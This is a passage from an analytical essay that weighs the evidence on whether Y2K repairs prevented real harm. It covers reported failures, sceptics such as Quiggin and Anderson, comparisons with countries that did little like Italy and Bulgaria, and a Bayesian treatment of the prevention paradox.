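Some failures were harmless partly through luck. Systems that warn of dangerous changes in wind near the ground stopped at eight American airports for up to two hours and 12 minutes. The Federal Aviation Administration had no backup for them, and Willemssen noted that the outage could have affected flights if the weather had been severe. Staff restored the systems by restarting them.

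The Pentagon's loss of satellite intelligence is harder to interpret because a Y2K repair may have caused it. Shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time, a ground station stopped processing data from a group of reconnaissance satellites. Thomas writes that a faulty repair caused a complete loss for two and a half hours, and that the attempt to correct it left very little data for several days. Willemssen confirms the failure but does not give a cause, and says that backup procedures met the military's most urgent needs until full service returned on 3 January. If Thomas is right, the failure shows how much depended on the ground station, but not what would have happened without repairs.

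Repairs also caused damage elsewhere. Thomas describes an Australian utility whose hastily installed replacement system could not issue accurate bills or collect direct debits. The utility ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. Thomas was an expert witness in the lawsuit that followed. A full account of what remediation achieved would have to count failures like this one against the benefits.

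### The list of nuclear shutdowns

The most alarming entry in Thomas's list of failures after the date change is "15 nuclear reactor shut-downs" in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. His source was a news story that is no longer online, and reports from the time give good reason not to rely on it.

Reuters' *Three Nuke Plants Burp* (1999) reports that the American nuclear regulator announced outages at three plants on 31 December but thought normal repairs and maintenance were the likely cause. Several of the country's 103 nuclear plants were shut for maintenance on any given day, so some would have been shut around New Year even without computer faults. EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* reports that two American reactors shut down unexpectedly in the 30 hours before midnight, one because of a turbine problem and the other because of a transformer problem. American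 plants did have date faults, but these affected things like weather data and a display of monthly trends.

The evidence from abroad is similar. The Seattle Post-Intelligencer's *Worldwide Y2k Rings In With No Major Glitches* (2000) reports that a computer linked to radiation monitors failed in Japan, but the operators did not think the failure serious enough to shut the plant. It also reports minor glitches at two Spanish plants, which staff quickly fixed. Grossman's *Y2K Came and Went* recounts that computers at another Japanese plant, Fukushima Number 2, reset their dates to February 2036. The nuclear industry had real Y2K faults, but these reports do not support the claim that the bug shut down 15 reactors.

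The list's claim of power cuts in Hawaii also looks doubtful, because Willemssen said four weeks later that no reported Y2K error had interrupted energy, telecommunications or water services in the United States.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Thomas led Deloitte's Y2K services and was the final auditor of the Y2K programme for British air traffic control. He sold repairs, though, and so did the people behind some of his best stories. To his credit, he also reports things that embarrass his own trade. He says suppliers forced customers into unnecessary upgrades by refusing to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. However, he puts newspaper reports, personal recollections and items from the web in one list, so readers who skip the endnotes will give them equal weight.

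De Jager told Columbia Engineering that his scary essay was not why companies spent billions. He said they tested their systems hoping to prove him wrong, and discovered that he was right. This is a good argument about companies that tested first, but it is less convincing about spending driven by auditors and lawyers, who wanted proof of compliance whether or not a fault was dangerous.

The column in Communications of the ACM goes further and estimates that 99% of the money spent on fixing Y2K was well spent, because it is hard to waste money by fixing a system that people will keep using. But repairing a real fault can be a waste if the fault would only have printed the wrong year on a report. The Conversation asserts that there is "ample evidence" from exercises and code reviews that Y2K would have been much worse without repairs, but gives no examples.

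The astronomer Clifford Stoll, who publicly criticised the Y2K effort, told Columbia Engineering that computers had always got dates and times wrong without serious consequences. The counts from Kraft and from Rohm and Haas suggest he was right about most machines. But he was wrong to generalise, because a wrong date that is harmless in one program can cause a medical error in another, as PathLAN shows.

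Companies' reluctance to report failures makes the evidence harder to judge. De Jager pointed out that a bank unable to move money would be unlikely to call a newspaper, because its customers would rush to withdraw their savings. But some reports of failures were false, including one about a hospital dispensing system that regulators investigated.

### Whether the failures would have spread

Engineers worried about two ways in which local faults could become a wider crisis. The first was a chain reaction, in which bad data or a stopped service at one organisation brought down the next. The pharmaceutical company's production line is a small example, and in the case of the duplicate card charges, errors passed from merchants to their customers. None of the cases above involved a chain reaction that would have stopped a whole industry.

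The other danger was that many systems would fail at the same moment because they shared the same fault. Chemical plants have several layers of protection, so one broken device seldom causes an accident. But if a reactor's stirrer and its emergency shutdown system both contained the bug, they might fail together. The Chemical Safety Board took this possibility seriously and said the outcome of multiple failures was unclear, so its finding that no single fault would be catastrophic is only partly reassuring.

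Electricity mattered most, because almost everything else depended on it. ABB Review (1999), published by a company that makes power equipment, said that current would keep flowing even if someone switched off the computers in the network control centre, and that more than 90% of the components used in a system were unaffected by the bug. According to Willemssen, one power station in Kazakhstan could not afford to replace its faulty systems, so from 1 January its staff ran a process by hand. They managed it, though they found it difficult with 250 devices to control at every power unit.

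Thomas gives two main reasons why the feared chain reactions did not happen. The largest companies had repaired their own systems and their connections to others, and systems depended on each other less tightly than experts had feared. Only the first reason is a result of the repairs, since the looser connections would have limited the damage even without them.

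## Evidence that places which did little were also spared

If the repairs prevented a disaster, places that skipped them should have suffered one. Pinker wrote that these places did not, but he named no country or business. The economist John Quiggin makes the same argument in far more detail. The Australian Financial Review published his column "Y2k bug may never bite" in September 1999, before the rollover.

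### Italy, Russia and Eastern Europe

Quiggin compares the English-speaking countries, which ran large programmes to check almost everything, with countries that started late or hardly started. His main example is Italy, whose official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999. The committee's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs were inadequate. Quiggin says people in Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the bug because they had more urgent problems.

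Many experts expected these countries to suffer for the delay. In September 1999 the US Senate's Y2K committee named China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers as particular worries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*, the committee thought that foreign failures might cause a "low-to-moderate downturn" in the American economy and affect petrol prices, though the Energy Department disagreed about the oil. In November the British awareness body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year.

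No such disruption followed, although there were many small failures. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed faults in dozens of countries. Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari lost its data for 1999, and 20 small Italian towns had problems. In the Russian Far East, a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people without heating. The committee could not check these reports. Even if they are all true, they are compatible with Quiggin's argument, because rich countries that had spent heavily had similar faults.

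The list is probably incomplete. The Deseret News reported that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that many people abroad "were simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems". On the website where governments reported their status, 32 countries declared no incidents, though reliable news services had reported many there. But an embarrassed government can hide a lost court file much more easily than a national power cut. Under-reporting makes it hard to compare the number of small faults in Italy and Britain, but it barely affects the finding that neither country had a serious disruption.

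Some people who had worked on the repairs were puzzled too. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international banking group on Y2K, had expected "some significant blowouts". When a reporter asked her why late starters had done so well, she replied, "That question is plaguing all of us, although some people won't admit it." The exchange appears in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

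### Small businesses

The same puzzle arose within rich countries. The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, and surveys had found many of them unprepared. Yet few of these businesses reported failures in January 2000.

Quiggin quotes the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which explained that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. In surveys before the rollover, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, but the public had heard about almost none of them. The Council took this as a sign that staff could fix most Y2K problems without inconveniencing anyone.

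Quiggin uses this explanation to argue against the Council. If it is right, most small businesses successfully used "fix on failure", which means leaving a possible fault alone and repairing it only if it causes trouble. He thinks large organisations could have done the same for all but a few mission-critical systems.

Evidence from small firms may not apply to large ones. Robin Guenier, the head of Taskforce 2000, pointed out that a small firm with a broken invoicing program can write invoices by hand until it is fixed, but a bank with millions of accounts can't fall back on manual work. Guenier had more trouble explaining why so many unprepared organisations escaped. In *Y2K aftermath* (2000), he called them lucky, like a homeowner who buys no insurance and whose house doesn't burn down.

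Luck is a poor explanation for why a very large number of unprepared firms escaped ruin, though it could explain why one or ten did. If a thousand unprepared businesses each had a 5% chance of a ruinous failure, and the failures were independent, about 50 would be ruined. Guenier partly conceded the point, writing that "perhaps the bug wasn't as big a threat as it seemed".

Some small businesses did suffer failures or harm their customers. The 7,000 American merchants who charged customers twice in January had skipped an available upgrade. They were only about 0.03% of the country's small businesses, but that count covers users of a single product. The Senate committee also reported malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France, compared with about 5% of private firms in Britain, where the government had campaigned much harder. This difference is what one would expect if the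 British campaign helped, but the British figure also includes larger firms, and the committee doesn't explain how either figure was collected.

### Ross Anderson's survey of Cambridge

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, complained that many organisations had spent large sums on the bug but refused to share what they found. He sat on his university's Y2K committee and published its findings in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) on 11 December, three weeks before anyone could know the outcome.

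Anderson had taken the Y2K threat seriously. The possibility of chaos was one of his reasons for buying a secluded country house with a well and a wood-fired stove in 1996. In the 1980s he had worked for a bank that installed accounting software despite his boss's warning that it would start to fail in 1999. The boss resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune fixing the software.

But he had also seen computer companies exaggerate. For years they had sponsored papers claiming that an average firm could not survive long without its computers. Then, in the early 1990s, an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, yet nobody reported a firm going out of business.

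At a seminar in July 1998, Anderson gave the university his odds for what the bug would do to Britain:

- 5% for serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system.
- 15% for lesser but still significant disruption, such as the failure of local utilities in some areas.
- 60% for harm caused indirectly by business failures overseas.
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy.

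Anderson meant the 5% only as an order of magnitude, and he described his view as fairly typical of engineers working on the bug at the time. Together the odds gave an 80% chance of some measurable harm. What happened was closest to the outcome he had rated at 20%, which isn't unlikely enough to show that his odds were wrong. The 60% is more revealing because it shows that he, like the Senate committee, expected most of the trouble to come from abroad, where he and the committee had the least information.

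Cambridge was a good place to test these fears. It was a federation of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, with 7,000 staff and a turnover of £300 million. Its colleges worked like hotels, its medical staff treated patients, its scientists ran particle accelerators and gas turbines, and one unit flew aircraft. Each department listed its systems, identified the mission-critical ones, and then tested them or asked the supplier about them. Most systems were fine. Anderson sorted the faulty ones into five classes:

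| Class | Example | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| The date needed resetting after New Year | Mostly PCs, and a few instruments such as pH meters | Planned to reset it by hand |
| The users said that the failure would not matter | A 24-hour heart recorder that would put the wrong date on its tape | Left it alone |
| The fault was the researchers' own business | Instruments that departments had built themselves | Let the researchers decide |
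| The system would have failed without a software patch | Large equipment such as NMR scanners | Installed the manufacturer's patch |
| The system would fail and no patch existed | Several radiation counters, three intruder alarms and two door-entry systems | Replaced it |

These returns probably overstated the problem. Some departments wanted to replace PCs that others planned to fix by resetting the date, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom.

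Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have had a serious effect on the university even if everyone had ignored them until January. When an electronic door lock fails, for example, someone can fit a metal one in half an hour. The most worrying case was the central accounting system. Its replacement was running late, which left several departments with faulty systems of their own. Those departments could run two copies of the old software, one for orders from 1999 and one for 2000, or go back to paper, as Anderson's laboratory wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month. He judged that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and called its effort "instructive rather than effective".

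This is better evidence for the false-alarm reading than anything Pinker cites. Anderson had inspected the faults, had no repairs to sell and published before the event. But when he looked for a potential catastrophe, he set aside the fourth class, because manufacturers had supplied patches for it anyway. All the university's major capital equipment that had the bug was in that class. The survey therefore shows that Cambridge gained little from its own checking once its suppliers had done their work, but not what would have happened if the suppliers had done nothing.

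Anderson was fairly optimistic overall, but he still thought a large company might collapse because it could neither repair its central systems nor work around them. He had heard rumours that at least one British bank was deceiving itself about its readiness, and he expected some disruption to utilities in countries that had left the work too late. Neither the collapse nor the disruption happened on any noticeable scale, so even his forecast was too pessimistic.

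### Quiggin's forecast for 2000

Quiggin believed that anyone could have seen by mid-1999 that the danger was small. He used figures from the Gartner Group, a consultancy that had done much to promote concern about the bug. Gartner estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen in 1999, as programs began to handle later dates, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of that year. The number of failures still to come should therefore be a fixed multiple of the number in 1999:

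failures from 1 January 2000 = failures in 1999 × 65/35 ≈ 1.9 × failures in 1999

Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero failures, even without further repairs.

Seeing no failures is not the same as having no risk of them. Suppose that critical failures happen independently and that the average number to expect in 1999 was λ. The probability of seeing none is then e^−λ. If λ was 3, this is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, a clean record in 1999 is therefore compatible with an expected three failures that year, which implies:

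3 × 65/35 ≈ 5.6 failures later

Twenty-five years later, Quiggin remembered Gartner's figure for failures before 2000 as about 30%, which would raise the result to 7. Either number would have been bad for a few organisations, but half a dozen scattered failures would not have been a catastrophe, so the correction does little to weaken the forecast.

A quiet 1999 was not much reassurance about embedded systems. Accounting programs that handled future dates could fail that year, but a machine that used only the current date could not fail until midnight on 31 December. A Gartner chart in the Senate committee's final report shows a separate spike for embedded systems at the rollover. Quiggin argued separately that a machine that depended on the right date would already have failed, because replacing its battery would reset its clock. The tests of late 1999, which found almost no faulty chips,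 support him.

There may also have been more failures in 1999 than were publicly known, because companies did not disclose many of their glitches. In the last days of December, after Quiggin's column appeared, thousands of British card terminals began rejecting cards. If that counts as one critical failure, his method gives an estimate of about two more.

A larger difficulty is that organisations had already repaired many of their critical systems by 1999. If, for illustration, they had removed 99% of the critical faults, three expected failures in 1999 would correspond to 300 that year without any repairs, and about 560 more from January 2000. Nobody knows the true percentage, so we cannot infer from the quiet of 1999 what would have happened without repairs.

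Quiggin's forecast concerns only "additional remediation", so it is a good argument for cutting back in mid-1999 but a weak one for never having started. He adds that, among organisations whose 2000 financial year began during 1999, even some poorly prepared ones had no significant problems. Pundits had also predicted widespread failures for 1 January and 9 September 1999, and for the days when programs looking 180, 90 or 30 days ahead would first have to handle dates in 2000. Anderson observed that all these days passed "without even a ripple".

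Events in the following months also supported Quiggin's view. In January 2000, a writer for Computer Weekly suggested that only 5% of the problems had emerged. The other 95% never caused notable trouble, and governments that had planned to run programmes for years closed them within months.

### How officials explained the calm abroad

From about 1996, Anderson noticed that companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums on Y2K while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, which used similar equipment, did nothing. "They could not both be right," he wrote. He reasoned that either consultants were fleecing British industry or some countries were heading for severe disruption. The disruption never came, but officials replied that both sides could have been right, and gave several reasons.

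One explanation was that many countries depended less on computers. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, said in an interview that most power and telephone systems in developing countries used analogue gauges and controls, which the date did not affect (Office of International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). Some power stations in Russia and Ukraine did have faulty automatic controls, and staff ran the stations by hand. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2001) recounts this. Its author, Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist in Washington, had attended a conference where Y2K managers compared notes in late January 2000.

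Another explanation was that outsiders had known very little about foreign preparations. The Senate committee admitted that it had been hard to get accurate information, and thought that forecasters had underestimated both how much work took place in the last two months of 1999 and the influence of multinational companies. Umpleby tells a story from Italy. When the national coordinator finally began calling the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinationals that depended on the utilities had apparently been working with them for some time, and nobody had told the government.

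Quiggin notes that governments quietly dropped plans to evacuate diplomats from Eastern Europe even though those countries had done little or no extra work, and he infers that officials no longer believed in the threat. Umpleby gives a different explanation for the American embassies. He says American officials asked multinationals why they seemed so calm, and learned that local utilities were in good shape because the companies had been helping them. Umpleby heard this from people who had worked on Y2K, and he hedges it with "seems" and "apparently". If the account is right, the officials had changed their minds about how ready these countries were, not about whether the bug was dangerous.

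The Italian utilities would be an example of spillover, the protection that unprepared countries and firms got from repairs made or paid for by others. The Conversation points out that software companies also protected customers who had never thought about the bug, because they released their patches worldwide. Umpleby says that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused the most concern, which run power networks, gas pipelines and chemical plants. A repair by one of them could therefore help utilities in many countries.

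Late starters also had an easier job, because automated tools had cut the cost of repairs to a few cents a line. In 1996 experts had expected a shortage of programmers to push the cost above $4 a line by 1998, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000). Late starters could also use what others had learned. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which people tested for about a year before concluding that there was no problem. A country that started in 1999 could skip those tests.

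Some of the late work was very crude. The Senate committee says most fixes outside the United States consisted of setting the computer's clock back to an earlier year. Setting the clock back counts as remediation, but it also supports Quiggin, because it suggests that many systems could get through January with a stopgap and wait for a proper repair.

### Quiggin's rejoinders

Quiggin accepts that very poor countries with few computers had little to fear, but calls this explanation "absurd" for Italy, where computers were widely used. He also thinks that among countries that used computers heavily, those with the oldest equipment should have suffered most, because the worst faults were said to be in old mainframes and programs from the 1970s and 1980s.

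This reply is strong for Italy but weaker for Russia. Old equipment was dangerous if it was digital, but much of what Koskinen described was too old to contain a computer. Countries that had computerised early and never modernised would have been in the most danger, and none of the officials identified which countries those were.

Quiggin also doubts that late starters could have "piggybacked" on American work, because officials had insisted that organisations must check vast numbers of individual devices, and Americans could not check the devices in other countries. But two devices of the same model usually behave alike, so testing one can make many other tests unnecessary, as with Koskinen's lifts. Anderson's experience suggests, however, that this sharing worked badly in places. Hundreds of British hospitals and research institutes had to write to the same equipment makers, and got evasive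 replies.

His last rejoinder, and the hardest to answer, is that if Italy could safely copy other people's work, Australia could have done the same. Not every country can wait for someone else to go first, but a fairly small one could have waited and spent much less. Koskinen answered that large institutions could not have finished in time if they had started later. American federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still busy in mid-1999. That justifies an early start on large, complicated systems, but not early testing of the small ones in Australian offices.

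### Did Italy do almost nothing?

The Cooperation Center tried to measure how much effort different countries had made. It took estimates of public and private Y2K spending in 1999 from the market research firm International Data Corporation. It then divided them by the number of telephone lines, as a rough substitute for the number of digital systems, which nobody had counted. Thomas quotes three of the results:

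| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

On this measure, Italy spent half as much as the United States. Even if the $2.5 billion estimate is badly wrong, Italy still spent a substantial amount. Guenier also insisted that large Italian companies had not ignored the bug, although his organisation had been telling travellers to avoid Italy a few months earlier.

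These figures make Italy's effort look closer to America's than it was, though, because they cover only one year. The Americans had done much of their work before 1999, while the Italians had mostly just begun. If Italy spent nothing in other years and the United States spent about $100 billion in total, then Italy spent $97 per line and the United States roughly $580. The true ratio of American to Italian spending per line is probably between two to one and six to one. Either way, Italy spent some money, but much less than the United States, and its January was just as quiet.

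Across the 50 countries in the index, spending per telephone line ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Bulgaria is a much better example than Italy of a country that did almost nothing. The only Bulgarian fault on the Senate committee's list is that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight. But officials could plausibly say that fewer of Bulgaria's important systems were digital, and a count of telephone lines doesn't show whether its power stations ran on computers.

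Slate offered another defence in 2009, noting that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Analysts cited by the Senate committee agree, but this doesn't address the sceptics' question, which was about the countries that spent less.

Settling the matter would require a country or large organisation that had many date-dependent systems, made no repairs and got none from its suppliers. None of the sceptics or officials produced such a case. Italy made repairs, Bulgaria may have had few date-dependent systems, and Cambridge received patches from its suppliers.

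### Critical systems and everything else

Repairing critical systems may have been worthwhile even if checking everything else was not. The comparison with places that did little provides little evidence against repairing critical systems, because hardly anyone skipped that work. By Quiggin's own account, Italian organisations worked on their critical systems. In Russia and Ukraine, engineers repaired essential equipment with American and European help. Most small businesses had no systems that they could not do without for a few days.

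The evidence against checking everything else is much better. Quiggin sat on the board of an Australian government body that mainly wrote reports and had no date-critical systems, yet the official advice extended to checking its microwave ovens. Organisations in other countries ignored such things and came to no visible harm. PathLAN, the hospital program that miscalculated women's ages, shows that a system could seem to work normally while containing a dangerous fault, but this is a reason to check medical software rather than microwave ovens.

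The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Quiggin has always made an exception for mission-critical systems. The Cooperation Center admits that people too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready. It says a "failure" in an embedded system often meant only that managers lacked correct information, while the service continued. It praises the world for repairing critical infrastructure first and leaving lesser problems for later.

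Nobody seems to have found out how much of the Y2K money went on each kind of work, and the question is still disputed. Umpleby called Y2K a "large-scale social experiment" and urged social scientists to compare how different countries had responded. Slate wrote in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had looked into the question since the Senate committee closed. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin still knew of almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or whether the spending was worthwhile. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had worked on the preparations, told Slate he guessed that 80 to 90% of the money was well spent. Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted, but neither has a breakdown of the spending to prove his view.

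## What a disaster that did not happen can prove

Quiggin recalls that on 1 January 2000 "everyone claimed victory". Sceptics like him had predicted a non-event, and the people behind the repairs pointed to systems that worked. A few people who believed in a general collapse even suggested that it had happened and that somebody was hiding it. Quiggin says hardly anyone has changed their mind in the 25 years since. Some of this may be stubbornness, but by late 1999 the sceptics and most people who trusted the repairs also expected the same quiet night, so it was little evidence for either view over the other.

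### Two meanings of the prevention paradox

People often call this difficulty the prevention paradox, meaning that successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the term in the British Medical Journal in 1981 with a different meaning. He was describing measures that can be "brilliant for the population", in the words of Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, and still do very little for any one person. Seat belts save many lives, yet most people who wear one would have come to no harm without it. Rose worried that people would not change their habits for so small a personal benefit. His paradox gives no reason to doubt that seat belts work, because researchers can compare deaths with and without them.

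The newer sense of "prevention paradox" became common during the Covid-19 pandemic. The health news site CodeBlue quotes the German virologist Christian Drosten telling The Guardian in April 2020 that a prevention paradox had set in. Germany's hospitals were coping, so people could not see why their shops had to shut and said the government had overreacted.

*Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a disease puts many of its victims in intensive care, hospitals fill up while only a small share of the population is ill. Governments therefore have to keep infections very low, and if they succeed, most people never know anyone who has the disease.

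Contreras and colleagues go on to call knowing nobody who is ill a "strong indicator" of successful control. That is true only if we already know that the disease is dangerous and would otherwise have spread, since people would also know nobody who was ill if it had never been much of a threat. Comparing regions supports the claim better, because where governments acted late or did too little, many people did know someone who had caught Covid, sometimes severely. Drosten made a similar comparison, complaining that Germans looked only at Germany and not at New York or Spain.

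The sociologist Robert Merton described a related effect in a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), where he defined a "suicidal prophecy" as one that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. He had already discussed the idea in 1936, and Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* calls it the "self-defeating prediction". Econlib's example is that warnings of mass starvation earlier in the 20th century helped spur the farming advances that made it unlikely. Pinker treats the same history as a prediction that proved wrong because farming improved and families became smaller, and he gives the warnings no credit for the improvement in farming.

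In Merton's effect, the prediction changes what happens, while the newer prevention paradox concerns what people conclude afterwards. Y2K would be an example of both if the warnings led to repairs that prevented a disaster and people then decided there had been no danger. But a mistaken warning could also have been followed by a burst of activity and a quiet New Year.

Merton's main example is an imaginary bank that is healthy in 1932 but collapses because a false rumour of insolvency sends depositors rushing to withdraw their money. Anyone who spread the rumour can point to the collapse as proof. We know the rumour was false only because Merton tells us that the bank was solvent beforehand. To judge the Y2K warnings, we would need to know the condition of the world's computer systems before the repairs, and how much harm their faults would have done.

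### What a quiet night should do to a belief

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much evidence should change a belief. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Suppose that an observer in December 1999 sees a 50% chance that Y2K is a serious threat, meaning that it would have caused widespread disruption if nobody anywhere had made repairs. The observer's country has finished its repairs, so a quiet night is 90% likely even if the threat is serious. If the threat is not serious, a quiet night is certain.

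Now picture 200 possible worlds that fit everything the observer knows. The threat is serious in 100 of them, and 90 of those have a quiet night. It is not serious in the other 100, and all of those have a quiet night. That makes 190 quiet worlds, and the threat was serious in 90 of them:

90 / (90 + 100) ≈ 47%

The observer should therefore move from 50% to 47%, which is hardly a change at all.

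Next, suppose that the quiet night happens in a country that made no repairs and got no help from anyone else's. If the threat was serious, a quiet night there was only 10% likely:

10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%

This is the sort of result Pinker needs. But spillover from other people's repairs could also have kept an unprepared country quiet. If it raises the chance of a quiet night from 10% to 60%, the sum becomes:

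60 / (60 + 100) ≈ 38%

The percentages are invented, and people did not all start at 50%. The last three columns of this table give the belief after the quiet night for three different starting points:

| Where the night was quiet | Chance of quiet if the threat was serious | Started at 10% | Started at 50% | Started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired country | 90% | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| Unrepaired country, no spillover | 10% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
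| Unrepaired country, with spillover | 60% | 6% | 38% | 84% |

A sceptic who put the chance that Y2K was a serious danger at 10% and a worried engineer who put it at 90% would barely change their estimates after a quiet night in a repaired country. If repairs elsewhere had not protected an unrepaired country, a quiet night there would lower both estimates, the engineer's to below 50%. If this spillover had been strong, the engineer could remain worried. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how much protection spillover gave, which nobody measured.

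The 90% represents trust in the repairs. Someone who thought in December 1999 that the repairs had only a 50% chance of being enough should have lowered their belief that the danger was real from 50% to 33% after the quiet night. People who had complained until the last minute that the work was inadequate therefore had more reason to change their minds than people who had trusted it.

The same goes for those who expected trouble abroad. The Senate committee and Taskforce 2000 had warned about Italy, so they must have thought a quiet night there fairly unlikely if the threat was serious. After it, they could become less sure of the threat or decide that Italy had been better protected than they had thought. Quiggin says that supporters of the repairs suggested "some form of herd immunity", and he is right to be suspicious of an explanation that appeared after the result. But the explanation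 had some basis, because the manufacturers' patches and the reported work of multinationals in Italy both predated the rollover.

Pinker could reply that many unprepared countries were quiet, not just one. If ten such countries each had a 60% chance of a quiet night under a serious threat, and their chances were independent, all ten would be quiet only 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). The observer who started at 50% would end below 1%. But the chances were not independent, because the same manufacturers supplied many of these countries. In the extreme case, where one set of patches protected either all ten countries or none, ten quiet nights would be no stronger evidence than one, and the observer would stay at 38%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, so ten quiet countries are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than they would be if their chances were independent.

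All of this assumes that somebody would be around to notice the worse outcome, which is true of Y2K but not of human extinction.

### The elephant-repellent joke

In the usual version of the joke, a salesman offers elephant repellent in a town that has no elephants. When a customer points this out, the salesman replies that it shows how well the repellent works. Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for the quiet New Year to this salesman.

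The joke works because we know from the start that there are no elephants. We begin at almost 0%, and another night without elephants tells us nothing about the repellent. With Y2K, whether there was a serious danger is the very thing in dispute, so the joke assumes the answer. Suppose that the salesman worked in a village where elephants had trampled the crops the year before. A quiet season still would not prove that his product worked, but it would no longer be silly to ask. Programmers who had set a clock forward and watched a system fail were closer to those villagers, since they had at least seen an elephant. (At Kraft it was a small one.)

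Pinker's joke about repellent makes his case more memorable but no stronger. He also claims that countries and businesses that did not prepare for Y2K avoided disaster too. This is a proper argument, and its strength depends on how much they benefited from fixes made elsewhere.

Defenders of the repairs can also make the salesman's mistake. In NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), the former Homeland Security official Juliette Kayyem calls Y2K the best example of the "preparedness paradox", another name for the newer sense of the prevention paradox. "That effort was actually successful because nothing happened on January 1," Kayyem says. But Quiggin had also predicted that nothing would happen. Kayyem may well be right that the repairs worked, but an uneventful January 1 isn't enough to show it, and she offers no other evidence about Y2K in the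 interview.

A programmer who commented on Quiggin's essay complained that when nothing happens, journalists will say that people who prepared wasted money and that people who didn't were stupid but lucky. Quiggin agreed. The complaint is fair, and it also illustrates how easily people can fit a quiet outcome to whatever verdict they had already reached.

### What could break the tie

We need evidence of what the danger would have done if people had left it alone. One way to get it is to compare places that prepared to different degrees. Kayyem has a better example of this than Y2K. In 2011 the Onagawa nuclear plant in Japan was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima and was also hit by the tsunami, but its staff were ready to shut it down safely and it did not melt down. The two plants may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it is much better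 evidence than the safety of a prepared plant that the tsunami never reached.

Merton argued that unions drove Black workers to break strikes by excluding them. White unionists had given strikebreaking as their reason for the exclusion. As evidence, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had started to admit Black workers. This comparison tests his argument because it shows what happened when unions removed the supposed cause.

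Italy and small businesses did less to prepare for Y2K, so their outcomes can be compared with those of better-prepared countries and companies. But spillover makes the comparison less informative, because they also benefited from repairs that others made.

Tests before the event avoid part of this problem. If engineers set a clock forward and an unrepaired system fails, the result does not depend on what anyone else repaired, and nobody can adjust it after learning the outcome. People should use such results to adjust their initial estimate of the risk, before they take the uneventful rollover into account. But these tests usually cover one system at a time. A test that left a factory in Michigan locked, for example, is little evidence of whether the power supply would also have failed.

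Partial failures show what happened when a fault escaped repair. The harm PathLAN did, for example, was observed rather than predicted by a simulation. But the faults that escaped repair are not representative of the ones that people fixed. Organisations repaired their most important systems first, so the remaining faults probably make the original danger look smaller than it was. Reporters mostly cover the dramatic cases, though, which makes the remaining faults look worse.

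The most useful evidence is a measurement of how a cause produces harm, because scientists can use it to calculate what would happen if the cause were left in place. Programmers knew exactly how a two-digit year would upset a single calculation. But the size of the disaster would have depended on how failures spread between organisations and how quickly staff found ways around them, and nobody had similar numbers for either.

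It would have been fairly easy to test some of what the Y2K repairs prevented. A bank could have kept an unrepaired copy of its software and run it on a separate machine in January 2000, using copies of the day's real transactions. A few hundred such trials, on systems chosen at random, would have shown how often unrepaired systems failed and how badly. We would have learned more from them than from the past 25 years of argument about why so little went wrong, although they would not have shown how failures spread.

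### The ozone layer

Scientists did measure the mechanism that threatened the ozone layer, which lies high in the atmosphere and absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that went on to end most production of CFCs and similar chemicals, and the worst damage to the ozone layer did not happen.

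Told like this, the ozone story could also describe Y2K. Experts warned of a disaster, governments and companies paid for changes, and the disaster did not come. In one respect the evidence for ozone is even weaker, because no country can serve as a comparison the way Italy does for Y2K. Every country lives under the same atmosphere, so a country that ignored the treaty would still have received the full benefit of everyone else's restraint.

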